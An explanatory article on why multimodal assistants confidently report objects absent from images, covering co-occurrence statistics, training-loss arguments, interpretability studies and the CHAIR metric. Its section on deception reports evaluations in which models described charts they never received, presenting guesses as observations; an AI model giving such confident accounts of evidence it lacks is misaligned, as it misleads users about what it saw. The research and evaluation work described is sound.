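# Co-occurrence priors as a cause of confident false reports in multimodal assistants

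## What an assistant reports about an image, and what makes the report honest

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and produces text. Assistants built on such models describe photographs, answer questions about charts and operate software from screenshots. They sometimes report something that is not in the image, often something that most people would expect to find there. Suppose someone photographs a table set with a plate, a fork, a knife and a napkin, but no cup. They ask an assistant what is on the table, and it answers, "a plate, a fork, a knife, a napkin and a cup."

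The statement about the cup is a false report, meaning a statement that something is in an image or on a screen when it is not. The cup is an expected absent object, one that is missing from the picture but usually accompanies what is there. A likely source of the mistake is the model's co-occurrence prior, which is what the model has learned about which objects, attributes, actions or screen elements usually appear together. However, a patch of glare shaped like a rim could lead to the same sentence.

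### From the photo to the sentence

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder cuts the photo into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. A projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence and writes the answer piece by piece. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats this as the standard layout, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) documents a version of it in a family of open models. In Qwen3-VL, the projector merges each two-by-two block of patch features into a single vector, and extra links carry features from several layers of the encoder into layers of the language model, so the image enters at more than one point.

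The parts can differ enormously in size. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion parameters with no vision of its own. They trained only the projector between them, which has 50 million. Their formula for the whole is short:

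p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q is the question, and a is the answer. Z is the set of projected patches, emb(q) is the question in vector form, and f is the language model. The semicolon means that one set of vectors is placed after the other. Nothing in the formula marks the patches as better evidence than the words, and f processes both using everything it learned from text.

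The language model produces the sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token at each step. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes the process as a chain in which the tokens so far determine the model's state, the state determines the scores, and a selection rule picks one token, which joins the sequence for the next round. This selection step is called decoding. The rule may always take the top-scoring token, or it may draw one at random according to the model's probabilities.

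Suppose a model has written "a plate, a fork, a knife, a napkin and a", and gives "cup" a probability of 0.46, "glass" 0.30 and "spoon" 0.14 as the next word (invented figures). If the system always picks the most probable word, it writes "cup" every time; if it samples from these probabilities, it writes "cup" in 46% of runs. Either way, the user sees the word without its probability. A developer could use such probabilities to warn users, provided they were well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matched the share of claims that turn out to be true. Once "cup" is in the text, a follow-up question about its colour continues a conversation that already treats the cup as present.

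Lee and colleagues also tested the language model without images. On MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of university-level questions about pictures and diagrams, random guessing scores 12.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 42.3% with the images removed and 56.8% with them. Background knowledge and clues in the wording accounted for much of the score, so a correct answer does not prove that the model used the picture. These are exam questions, so the figures do not measure a prior about cups and plates, and on a set of more purely visual tasks the same model did no better than chance without images.

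### Counting which things go together

The co-occurrence count of two objects is the number of images in which both appear. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) counted co-occurrences among 80 object categories in 117,266 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They ignored how many of each object an image contained and where the objects were. Raw counts mislead because they also depend on how common each object is in COCO, where people appear with almost every other kind of object and toasters with almost none.

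Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed share of joint appearances with the share that chance predicts. Normalised PMI (NPMI) then scales the result to lie between −1 and 1:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / (−log₂ p(x, y))

In these formulas p(x) is the share of images that contain x, and p(x, y) the share that contain both.

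In an invented set of 800 photos, plates appear in 100, cups in 100, and both together in 50. So p(plate) and p(cup) are each 1/8, and p(plate, cup) is 1/16. If plates and cups appeared independently, they would appear together in 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 of the photos. The actual share is four times that, so a cup is four times as likely in a photo with a plate as in the set overall. PMI is therefore log₂ 4 = 2, and dividing it by −log₂(1/16) = 4 gives an NPMI of 0.5. If people appear in 400 of the 800 photos, including 50 of those with plates, then p(plate, person) is also 1/16. But this is exactly the share expected under independence, 1/8 × 1/2, so the NPMI of plate and person is 0, and a person is no more likely in a photo with a plate than in the set overall.

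Toaster and microwave, which Gairola and colleagues give as a typical pair, are towards the upper end of the scale. Toaster and giraffe are at the bottom because no image in the COCO set the researchers used contains both. The formula is undefined for that pair, since zero has no logarithm, and −1 is the limit that NPMI approaches as joint appearances become rarer. Gairola and colleagues had to generate artificial scenes to test models on such pairs.

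Rare objects cause a different problem, because PMI tends to be very high for rare events, according to the textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*. If two objects each appear in only one of the 800 photos, and it is the same photo, their PMI is log₂ 800, or about 9.6, based on that single photo. Normalising does not fix this, because the pair still gets the maximum score of 1. Gairola and colleagues therefore accept an object as a typical partner only if the two objects share at least five images.

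An NPMI of 0.5 describes a photo collection, while the prior is inside a model, so the NPMI can stand in for the prior only as far as the model's training data resembled the collection. It is also a poor guide to what is on any single table. Half of the plate photos in the invented collection have no cup, so an assistant that added a cup to every plate would be wrong half the time. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gave early evidence that models do something like this. It found that captions with hallucinated objects tended to have higher co-occurrence scores. That is a correlation in models now several generations old, and it doesn't explain why a learned expectation would ever outweigh a clear picture.

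### Six outcomes and three rates

A direct question, such as "Is there a cup in the picture?", makes mistakes easier to count. The cup is either present or absent, and the assistant says it is there, says it is not, or declines to answer. The figures below come from a hypothetical test using 100 photos with a cup and 100 without one.

| | Asserts the cup | Denies the cup | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
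| **Cup present** | true report: 85 | false denial: 9 | false abstention: 6 |
| **Cup absent** | false report: 18 | true denial: 70 | false abstention: 12 |

The rates follow from the cells:

- The false report rate is the number of false reports divided by the number of photos without the object: 18/100, or 18%.
- The false denial rate is the number of false denials divided by the number of photos with the object: 9/100, or 9%.
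- The false abstention rate is the number of declined answers divided by the number of photos that settle the question: 18/200, or 9%.

The table assumes that every photo settles the question. A clear photo of a dining table with no cup supports the answer "no", so declining counts as a mistake in the bottom row too. If a jug hides half the dining table, or the upload failed, then abstention (declining, or saying that the evidence is missing) is the right response, and such cases need to be counted separately. In a free description, the assistant can also be silent about the cup. If it lists only the plate and the fork, it has neither asserted nor denied that a cup is there.

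No single rate is worth much alone. An assistant that declines every question has a false report rate of zero and is useless.

A user sees only the answer and wants to know how far to trust it. In the invented test, 18 of the 103 reported cups are false, about 17%. If the same assistant is given 1,000 photos of which only 100 show a cup, and its rates stay the same, it makes 85 true reports and 162 false ones, so nearly two thirds of the cups it reports are not there. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that family of models, gives a "hallucination rate" of this second type, the share of factual claims that contain an error, for its tests on ordinary conversations. Such a figure is not comparable with a false report rate.

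### Errors, hallucinations and lies

An ordinary error is any wrong output, including a miscount or a wrong guess that the assistant flags as a guess. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination more strictly, as a wrong answer that expresses no uncertainty. This is probably the most useful definition. They chose it because "I'm not sure, but maybe a cup" gives the reader a cue to check, while "a cup" does not. The field has not settled on this usage. They audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major venues between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should keep hallucination apart from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

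On this definition, a false report is a hallucination that adds something to the scene. Denying that a fork in plain view is there is also a hallucination, but it is a false denial. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) separates objects that do not exist in the input from objects in the wrong place, and counts "There is a cup on the table" as the second kind of error if the cup is somewhere else. The photo in the opening case has no cup, so the assistant's answer is the first kind of error. If the photo showed a cup on the sideboard, the same answer would be an error of position.

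Kim and colleagues split hallucinations further by testing questions without images. They reworded each question and varied the instructions and decoding settings. If any version yields the correct answer, the knowledge was accessible and the error is a "semantic illusion"; if every version yields a confident wrong answer, it is a "confabulation". About ten paraphrases give stable labels. The test also suits the cup example, except for one counting rule. When every version is wrong and a single one expresses doubt, the scheme leaves the question out of the hallucination count, even if the original answer was confident and so gave its reader a false report.

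*NoLan* (2026) instead defines hallucination by its cause, as a response that is almost independent of the image, given the prompt. In symbols, I(y; v | x) is close to zero, where I measures how much the response y depends on the image v once the prompt x is fixed. Under this definition, an assistant that lists a cup for every table is hallucinating even when the table has one, but an assistant that looks closely and mistakes a sugar bowl for a cup is not. Here, "false report" refers only to the outcome, because an investigator can establish that by looking at the picture before investigating the cause.

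*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A speaker who sincerely believes a falsehood does not lie. A lie can also turn out to be true, as in a story by Sartre where a prisoner invents a hiding place for a comrade to mislead the guards, and the comrade happens to be there. The assistant's report of a cup is false, but nothing about the case shows that the model held contrary information and chose "cup" to mislead anyone.

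### Deception and the honest report

OpenAI defines deception broadly. In its system card, it applies the term when a response "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". In one test, OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and measured the share of deceptive responses. The share was 87% for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 9% for gpt-5-thinking. An answer that describes an image the model never received, with no sign of doubt, is a mirage. It counts as deceptive whether or not the model intended to fool the user, because it implies that the model looked at a chart when there was none. The category is broad enough that in 2026 OpenAI also listed "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it tested for in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

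On the narrower view, deception requires intent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the standard philosophical account, in which deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief, so accidental misleading does not count. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts this to language models by requiring that the model deliberately conceal or fabricate to sustain a belief that it "itself considers false". Shkolnikov argues for caution with the example of a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals. The transcript then looks like deceit, but the coins are independent and nothing in the program favours concealment for its effect on anybody.

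There is also a practical reason to keep the terms apart. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Deception* that hallucination calls for better data and calibration, while deception calls for adversarial testing and causal analysis. Their definition sits between the two views because it does not require intent but does require that the false belief can benefit the system. They would reclassify a hallucination as deception only if it recurs reliably, becomes more likely as the benefit rises, and demonstrably changes what people believe and do.

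OpenAI's definition has the advantage that a tester can apply it without deciding whether a model has intentions, which nobody can yet do with much confidence. A user who acts on an imaginary chart is also misled whether or not the model intended it. For the cup, the narrower view still seems to fit better, because the word "deception" would lead an investigator to look for a motive when the training statistics are the obvious place to start. But OpenAI's definition does capture the fact that the answer presents a guess as an observation, which a count of wrong objects misses.

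An assistant's report is honest if it separates what the image shows from what the model has inferred, and states when evidence is missing. This definition doesn't require a theory of what models intend. For the dining table, an honest report might be, "I can see a plate, a fork, a knife and a napkin. There is no cup in the picture." If a jug blocked the view, "there may be a cup behind the jug, as there often is with a place setting, but the photo doesn't show one" would also be honest, even though it includes an inference. If the upload failed, the honest answer is that no image arrived.

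This standard differs from accuracy. An assistant that reports a cup with every plate is right about half of the plate photos in the invented collection, but its reports on those photos are no more honest than the rest. An assistant that misidentifies a sugar bowl makes a false report, but arguably not a dishonest one.

Asking the assistant is not enough to tell these cases apart. A question such as "did you really see the cup?" adds tokens to the sequence, which changes the model's state before it answers. Shkolnikov argues that the reply may be a rationale produced after the fact, so it does not by itself establish what the earlier state contained. An investigator has to check the picture and, if the source of a claim is in doubt, alter the picture and see whether the claim changes.

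## How learned co-occurrence becomes a confident false statement

### Why a good observer uses context

A pale curved edge beside a plate could belong to a cup or a seashell. Anyone looking at a dining table would guess a cup first and usually be right, because cups stand beside plates far more often than seashells do. The setting is evidence about what the edge is, and an assistant that ignored it would read dim or cluttered photos less accurately than one that used it.

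A model may need little more than co-occurrence to answer questions about ordinary scenes. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models on ordinary images and on ContraSense, a set of images that defy common sense, then repeated the test without any images. Without the images, the models still averaged more than 95% on the ordinary questions but scored much lower on ContraSense. Co-occurrence was a poor guide to the unusual scenes, where a user most needs the assistant to look at the image.

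Background knowledge may also make up for weak vision. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues studied three models built on CLIP, a widely used image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. They switched off parts of self-attention, the mechanism through which positions in the sequence exchange information. They found that CLIP's features give the language model readable information about the image from the start, and that the language model can compensate when those features are deficient. Simply removing the prior would probably weaken this ability.

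### When the image counts for too little

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the setting with the picture. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this image if a cup is there, divided by the probability of getting it if no cup is there.

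Suppose, using illustrative numbers throughout, that 60% of dining tables have a cup, so the odds of a cup before looking are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The photo is a little dim and shows nothing that looks like a cup. Such a view is 4.5 times as likely without a cup as with one, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4.5. The odds fall to about 0.33, a probability of 0.25, so there is probably no cup.

Now suppose that the model counts the image at only a fifth of its strength. One way to write this is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power w, where 1 means full weight and 0 means that the image makes no difference:

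odds = 1.5 × (1/4.5)^w

With w = 0.2, the second factor is about 0.74, so the odds are 1.11 and the probability is about 0.53. If decoding always picks the likelier answer, the assistant writes "there is a cup", with no more hedging than it would use at a probability of 0.99.

In this example the answer flips once w falls below about 0.27. With a clearer picture, the answer stays correct under heavier discounting. If the image evidence favoured "no cup" by 50 to 1, a weight of 0.2 would leave the probability of a cup at 0.41, and the assistant would correctly deny the cup. So discounting does the most harm with small, dim or half-hidden objects, where the image evidence is real but moderate.

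A false report does not prove that the assistant discounted the evidence, though. If 95% of dining tables have a chair, the odds before looking are 19 to 1 in favor of a chair, and evidence of 4.5 to 1 against one lowers the probability to 0.81. An observer who weighed everything correctly would still expect a chair, and would be wrong about one time in five. The mistake in that case is saying flatly that there is a chair, when "there is probably a chair" would have been accurate.

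The exponent describes a model's behaviour, and the network need not contain any such setting. There is some evidence that models behave as if w were small. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic visual illusions so that the right answer changed, and many models gave the same answer as before. The paper lists several possible causes, including dominant language priors, low image resolution, and weak connections between image and text. The last two differ from a small w, because a language model that never receives the relevant detail could weigh its input correctly and still report a cup.

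### Why training permits this

One might expect training to correct a model that neglects the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that the usual training objective gives it surprisingly little reason to. Their argument starts from an image V, a question Q and a correct answer A. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct answer, and the loss is the average penalty:

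L = E[ −log p(A | Q, V) ]

For any particular question and image, the average penalty is the entropy of the correct answers plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The entropy measures how uncertain the answer is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The best possible model therefore reproduces the true probabilities given both question and image, and its loss is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains once both are known.

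Next, consider only models whose answers never change with the image. The same reasoning applies with the image averaged out. The best of these models reproduces the true probabilities given the question alone, and its loss is H(A | Q). Subtracting one loss from the other gives the cost of ignoring the image:

L(best without image) − L(best) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. When the question nearly determines the answer, this term is close to zero, and a model that ignores the image has almost the same loss as one that uses it.

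How much a model loses by ignoring the image depends on how predictable the answer is. Suppose every training photo shows clearly whether the object in question is present. If cups are on 60% of tables, a model that ignores the photos loses 0.97 bits per question about cups, close to the one-bit maximum for a yes-or-no answer. If chairs are at 95% of tables, it loses only 0.29 bits per question about chairs. Training therefore does least to make the model use the image for the objects that most often appear with tables. The loss is also averaged over the whole training set, so if one question in fifty is like the cup question and the wording determines the answer to the rest, ignoring the image adds only about 0.02 bits to the average loss. A model that gives the image too little weight, as in the odds example, loses less than that.

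The loss barely penalises a model for neglecting the image, but this result does not show that training ends in neglect, because the model with the lowest loss still uses the image whenever it adds any information. Ahmed and colleagues hypothesise that real models may not reach that lowest loss because the language model, having already learned from a vast amount of text, can predict many answers from the start of training, which leaves little error signal for the visual parts to learn from.

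Ahmed and colleagues also tested how far questions can be answered without the image in ten domains, from chest X-rays to documents and video frames. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. Seeing the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. They caution that these counts do not estimate the mutual information. Still, the range suggests that the argument matters a great deal in some domains and very little in others.

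### Filling in a missing image

Their second proposition concerns an image that is absent or has nothing to do with the question. If the training data contain no such cases, the loss does not depend on what the model does with them. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model behaves as if it averaged over the images that its training data make likely for that question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p(a | q, v*)

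Here p̂(v | q) is the probability of each image given the question, and v* is the most probable image. If someone asks "What colour is the cup?" and the upload fails, the model answers as though it had received a typical photo of a cup. It might say "white", which would be a mirage.

One half of the proposition, that the loss leaves these inputs unsupervised, follows directly from the definition as long as the training data contain no blank or mismatched images. Developers can change that by adding such images, as Ahmed and colleagues later do to train models to decline. The other half, the averaging, is an assumption about how a network generalises, and they do not derive it. Replacing the average with a single image also assumes that one kind of image is much more probable than the rest. If white and blue cups were equally common, no single image could represent the average, although decoding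 would still produce one colour.

The proposition would explain why mirages in medicine tend towards alarming findings. People collect and label medical images because something is visible in them, so the most probable image for a medical question may well show a disease.

A clear photo of a table without a cup is a different case, because the image is valid and training can supervise the answer by including questions about absent objects. Ahmed and colleagues do not claim to cover this case. It is plausible that the model fills in one uncertain corner of a photo just as it would fill in the whole, but this is an inference from their proposition and not part of it.

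### How one object suggests another

Neither proposition explains how the network internally links a table to a cup. In *Causal-LLaVA*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the vectors that represent objects in LLaVA, an open vision-language model from 2023 trained partly on data derived from COCO. At each of several stages of processing, they averaged the vectors for each type of object across many images. They then used principal component analysis, which compresses long vectors into a few dimensions, to plot "dining table" with the ten objects that most often appear with it.

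The eleven points showed little clustering after the image encoder but were tightly grouped after the projector. The encoder was frozen while LLaVA learned to follow instructions, whereas the projector was trained on the skewed data. The cluster persisted through the first 15 layers of the language model, loosened by layer 30, and was still clear at layer 40, the last before the output.

Hu and colleagues call these representations entangled. If the vector for a table is close to the vector for a chair, a later layer that responds to chairs will also respond somewhat to tables. A photo of a table with no chairs could therefore raise the probability of the word "chair" before the assistant has written anything. In the odds example, the prior would already be mixed into what looks like image evidence, and no later step could easily separate the two.

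However, the plots show only a correlation. Objects that often appear together also share backgrounds, lighting and uses, any of which could bring their average vectors closer. A two-dimensional plot can also hide differences between the full vectors.

The retraining experiment is closer to a causal test. Hu and colleagues added components to the projector and the final layer to separate companions, and the new plots showed them further apart. But false reports hardly changed. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the photo fell from 14.9% to 14.8%. The share of captions with at least one such object fell from 52.1% to 51.4% in LLaVA-1.5, and from 33.0% to 30.9% in the smaller original LLaVA. The separation may not have caused even these gains, because the new version also had more parameters and, for the original LLaVA, used a different batch size and learning rate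 in the first stage of training. If entanglement were the main cause of false reports, undoing it should probably have helped more.

### How words already written add to the pull

The prior can also affect a description through the text already written, because each new word depends on the words before it as well as on the image. After "a plate, a fork, a knife, a napkin and", ordinary English text very often continues with something to drink from. The model may then count the same evidence twice, since the plate in the photo has already raised the odds of a cup and the word "plate" adds no information about the table. If the written list still doubled the odds, they would rise from 1.11 in the earlier example to 2.22, and the probability of a cup would rise from 0.53 to 0.69.

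False objects become more common as a description goes on. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) divided 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5 into 4,989 separate claims. Of the objects mentioned in opening claims, 4.12% were false. The figure was 6.81% for second claims and 9.74% for third ones, and it reached 17.92% for all later claims. But position alone proves little, since a sensible describer starts with the large, obvious things and leaves the doubtful ones until last.

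Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, measured the image's influence directly by comparing LLaVA-1.5's probabilities for the next word with and without the image at each step. A large difference means the image matters to the choice. The difference was large for objects named early and dropped sharply after roughly the first fifth of the caption. The rate of false objects was about ten times as high in the remaining four fifths. Two decoding methods designed to weaken the prior, one of them contrastive decoding, kept the image's influence somewhat higher but did not reverse the decline.

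They then removed the earlier text and asked the same model to describe any element of the image in one word or phrase. For each object in the original caption, they recorded the probability the model gave to that object's name. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these probabilities scored 0.85 at separating real objects from false ones, while the original probabilities, taken in the middle of the caption, scored 0.69. The model and the photo were the same, so better information about the object was already available when the model wrote the caption. This is good evidence that the earlier text makes the estimate worse, although the instruction changed too.

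Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, removed false objects from the second sentence of a description. The later sentences then contained fewer false objects and more real ones. Because the researchers changed only the text and not the photo, this supports the causal claim that one false object in a description makes more of them likely to follow.

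True sentences can have a similar effect. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) added two accurate sentences about the image to the prompt and asked three older models for other details. The models then mentioned objects that weren't in the image earlier in their answers. Cropping the image to about a third of its area had the same effect, so the length of the answer is not by itself the cause.

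Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model tries to produce a complete description without repeating itself, and starts to extrapolate when it runs out of objects it recognises. This differs from the idea that one word prompts another that often appears with it, but the two could easily work together. The model would need another item, and co-occurrence would determine which one it added. In a further test with five different prompts per image, only about 30% of the false objects appeared in just one answer, so the scene evidently influences what the model invents. A co-occurrence prior would make false objects recur, but so would a misleading shadow in the photo.

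### Why attention is a poor guide

A model may invent an object because it stops using the image as it writes. Researchers often test this with attention weights, which measure how strongly each new word draws on each image patch. *IKOD* (2025) found that, across eight models, invented objects appeared later in captions than real ones, and average attention to the image was 0.1% to 9.7% lower for invented objects.

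Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, showed that comparing average attention to the image for real and false objects can mislead. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 5,000 COCO images, this attention fell as the caption went on for both kinds of object. At most positions, false objects received at least as much attention as real ones. Their average was lower only because they tended to come later.

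Suppose that real objects receive 0.30 units of attention early in a caption and 0.10 late, while false ones receive 0.32 and 0.12. If 80% of the real objects but only 20% of the false ones come early, the averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for false ones, even though false objects received more attention at both points. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Repetition also distorts the comparison, because assistants repeat real objects more often than false ones, and repeated mentions draw less on the image. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared first mentions at the same position, the difference largely disappeared.

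*Seeing but Not Believing* reports a compatible result, that models answering questions about images often attended to the right part of the picture while giving the wrong answer. An investigator therefore can't tell from an attention map whether a model neglected the image.

### Where in the network the evidence goes missing

A better vision encoder helps when the current one misses the relevant detail, but not when the detail reaches the language model and has no effect on the answer. Researchers distinguish the two cases with probes, small programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal vectors.

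*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with a direct readout of their image encoders. On tasks such as estimating depth and matching points between pictures, the full models did far worse than the encoders and often scored close to chance. The visual information was still present in the models, since probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder. The models' multiple-choice answers resembled those they gave without an image. The models thus failed to use available evidence, but the tasks did not involve absent objects.

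*NoLan* did test absent objects, and found that when LLaVA-1.5 gave false reports, its encoder alone was usually enough to determine whether the object was there. However, these cases came from POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in photos, and only from the part that picks absent objects at random. A toaster in a field is easier to rule out than a cup on a dining table, so the result may not extend to absent objects that would be expected in the scene.

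Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often each type of failure occurs. They asked models about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to test whether both the object and the right attribute could be read from its image vectors. Both could be read in 84.4% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6 (2024) and 70.0% of those by Qwen2.5-VL (2025). Because a probe can be wrong, they also measured how its results changed when they added noise to the object or blurred its surroundings. If their assumption about what these edits reveal is correct, the true shares are at least 77.5% and 61.0%.

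They then increased the attention from words to the object's part of the image. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the evidence and 12% of the others, which suggests that the probe detects something the model can use. Still, three quarters of the first group stayed wrong, and the method would not transfer easily to the missing cup, because an absent object has no region to attend to. The evidence in that case is that no cup appears anywhere on the table.

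The evidence is less clear for absent objects that the scene would lead a model to expect. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) examined three models on the adversarial part of POPE, which asks about absent objects that usually accompany what is in the photo. Zhang converted each middle layer's state into words as if that layer were the last. For 68% to 91% of the wrong answers, at least one middle layer had ranked the correct answer first.

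Most of these errors were missed objects, where the correct answer was "yes". According to Zhang, a middle layer was correct in fewer than 5% of false reports, where the correct answer was "no". The paper's own category counts for Qwen2.5-VL imply a much higher share, 24 of 42, so this figure is uncertain. If it holds, it undermines the idea that the model internally represented the cup's absence but reported a cup anyway. A middle layer that favoured "yes" for every photo would also be correct for nearly all missed objects and almost no false reports.

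Zhang also tested whether the correct middle-layer answers affected the output, using activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Zhang took states from questions that the model had answered correctly and inserted them into runs where it had answered incorrectly. Patching whole layers corrected none of 50 cases in LLaVA-1.5, none of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL and at most one of 50 in InternVL3. Patching single attention heads had a clear effect at only one head, in InternVL3, and that head did not directly encode "yes" or "no". A probe can evidently find an answer that the network does not use at that point, which is a reason for caution about any study that relies on probes alone. A finer method might still find a causal route.

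Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, provide the strongest causal evidence about false reports of expected objects. They gave five models the same adversarial questions, scrambled the image vectors with noise, then restored one component at a time to see how much it changed the answer. Some components had more effect when the model was right, and others when it made a false report. They then turned down the second group and tested the models on 400 new questions. False "yes" answers fell by between 40% and 76%, while accuracy dropped by no more than two percentage points. Turning down randomly chosen components did not produce this improvement.

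So these components contribute to false reports, but they may not carry a co-occurrence prior. Wherever accuracy stayed level or fell while false "yes" answers became rarer, wrong "no" answers must have become more common. Weakening a general bias towards "yes" would have the same effect. Liu, Zhong and colleagues point out that the intervention also reduced errors about relations between objects in three of the five models, but left errors about attributes mostly unchanged. They think co-occurrence may drive mistakes about both objects and relations. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the experiment did not vary co-occurrence.

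Other attempts to detect false reports from a network's internal computations have had modest success. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced which internal features influenced one another and used five summary measures to separate false output from correct output. These measures scored 0.68, compared with 0.55 for a simple baseline and 0.5 for guessing. This is a weak correlation, and the paper leaves interventions to future work.

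The causal evidence therefore covers only the later steps. Changing earlier text changes the false objects that appear later, and suppressing certain components makes false "yes" answers rarer. The evidence that co-occurrence in the training data shapes those components is still limited to correlations and the small gains of *Causal-LLaVA*. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train the same model on two collections that differ only in how often cups accompany plates, then show both versions the same table without a cup.

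## Testing image descriptions for objects that are not there

False reports are hard to count in free descriptions because the assistant chooses what to mention. The usual test uses photos whose contents people have labelled. The tester asks the assistant to describe each photo, lists the objects it names, matches them to the labels, and compares the unmatched objects with co-occurrence counts.

The photos usually come from COCO. *HIME* (2026) uses a common set-up of 500 random photos and the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses a similar prompt and caps each description at 512 tokens. With 500 descriptions, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so small differences between models may be noise.

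### Matching words to labels

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Earlier scores rewarded overlap with human captions and could rate a caption highly even if it mentioned an object that was not in the image. When developers trained one captioning model to raise such a score, the share of its captions with a false object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

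CHAIR covers the 80 COCO object categories. A program turns each word into its singular form and uses a list of synonyms to find the category, so "player" counts as a person. It also recognises compounds, so a hot dog does not count as a dog. An object counts as present if either the COCO labels or the human captions for that photo include it. The labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, and caption writers leave out much of what they see, so using only one source would overstate the error rate.

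There are two versions of the score:

CHAIRᵢ = false objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one false object / all captions

Suppose the opening photo of a table without a cup also shows no chair. The assistant writes, "A plate, a fork and a knife lie on a dining table. A cup stands beside the napkin, and there is a chair in the background." CHAIR counts five objects: the fork, knife, dining table, cup and chair. The last two are absent, so CHAIRᵢ is 2/5, or 40%, and the caption counts as one false caption. If the assistant also describes four other photos, correctly naming five objects in each, CHAIRᵢ for the set is 2/25, or 8%, and CHAIRₛ is 1/5, or 20%.

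Plates and napkins are not among the 80 categories, so the program ignores them, as it would an invented candle. Matching words also produces false alarms. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) excluded "orange" because the program kept counting the colour as the fruit. One way to estimate such noise is to run CHAIR on human captions as well, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes as common practice.

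A more serious problem for measuring honesty is that CHAIR counts any mention of an absent object as false, even when the assistant denies that the object is there or only guesses that it might be. If a picture has no cup, "There is no cup in the picture" and "there may be a cup behind the jug" both count as false mentions. A tester therefore has to separate denials and hedged guesses from plain assertions before using the score to measure false reports.

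CHAIR's fixed word list matters more as descriptions become richer. In *VALOR-EVAL*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 extract the objects and match them by meaning. On 20 COCO photos they relabelled by hand, they scored each method by the share of invented objects it found, with a deduction for wrongly flagging real ones. For descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-4V (2023), CHAIR scored 5.9% and their method scored 82.4%. CHAIR ranked GPT-4V as the most accurate of three models, while their method ranked it last. Twenty photos is a small sample, but the reversed ranking suggests that CHAIR is a poor basis for choosing an assistant.

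### Why a short caption can look better

Suppose the assistant had written only, "A fork lies on a dining table." CHAIRᵢ would fall from 40% to zero because the description ended before the assistant reached the doubtful objects. The assistant might still report a cup if the user asked about one. Coverage, or recall, is the share of labelled objects in the photo that the description mentions. It would fall from three out of three to two out of three.

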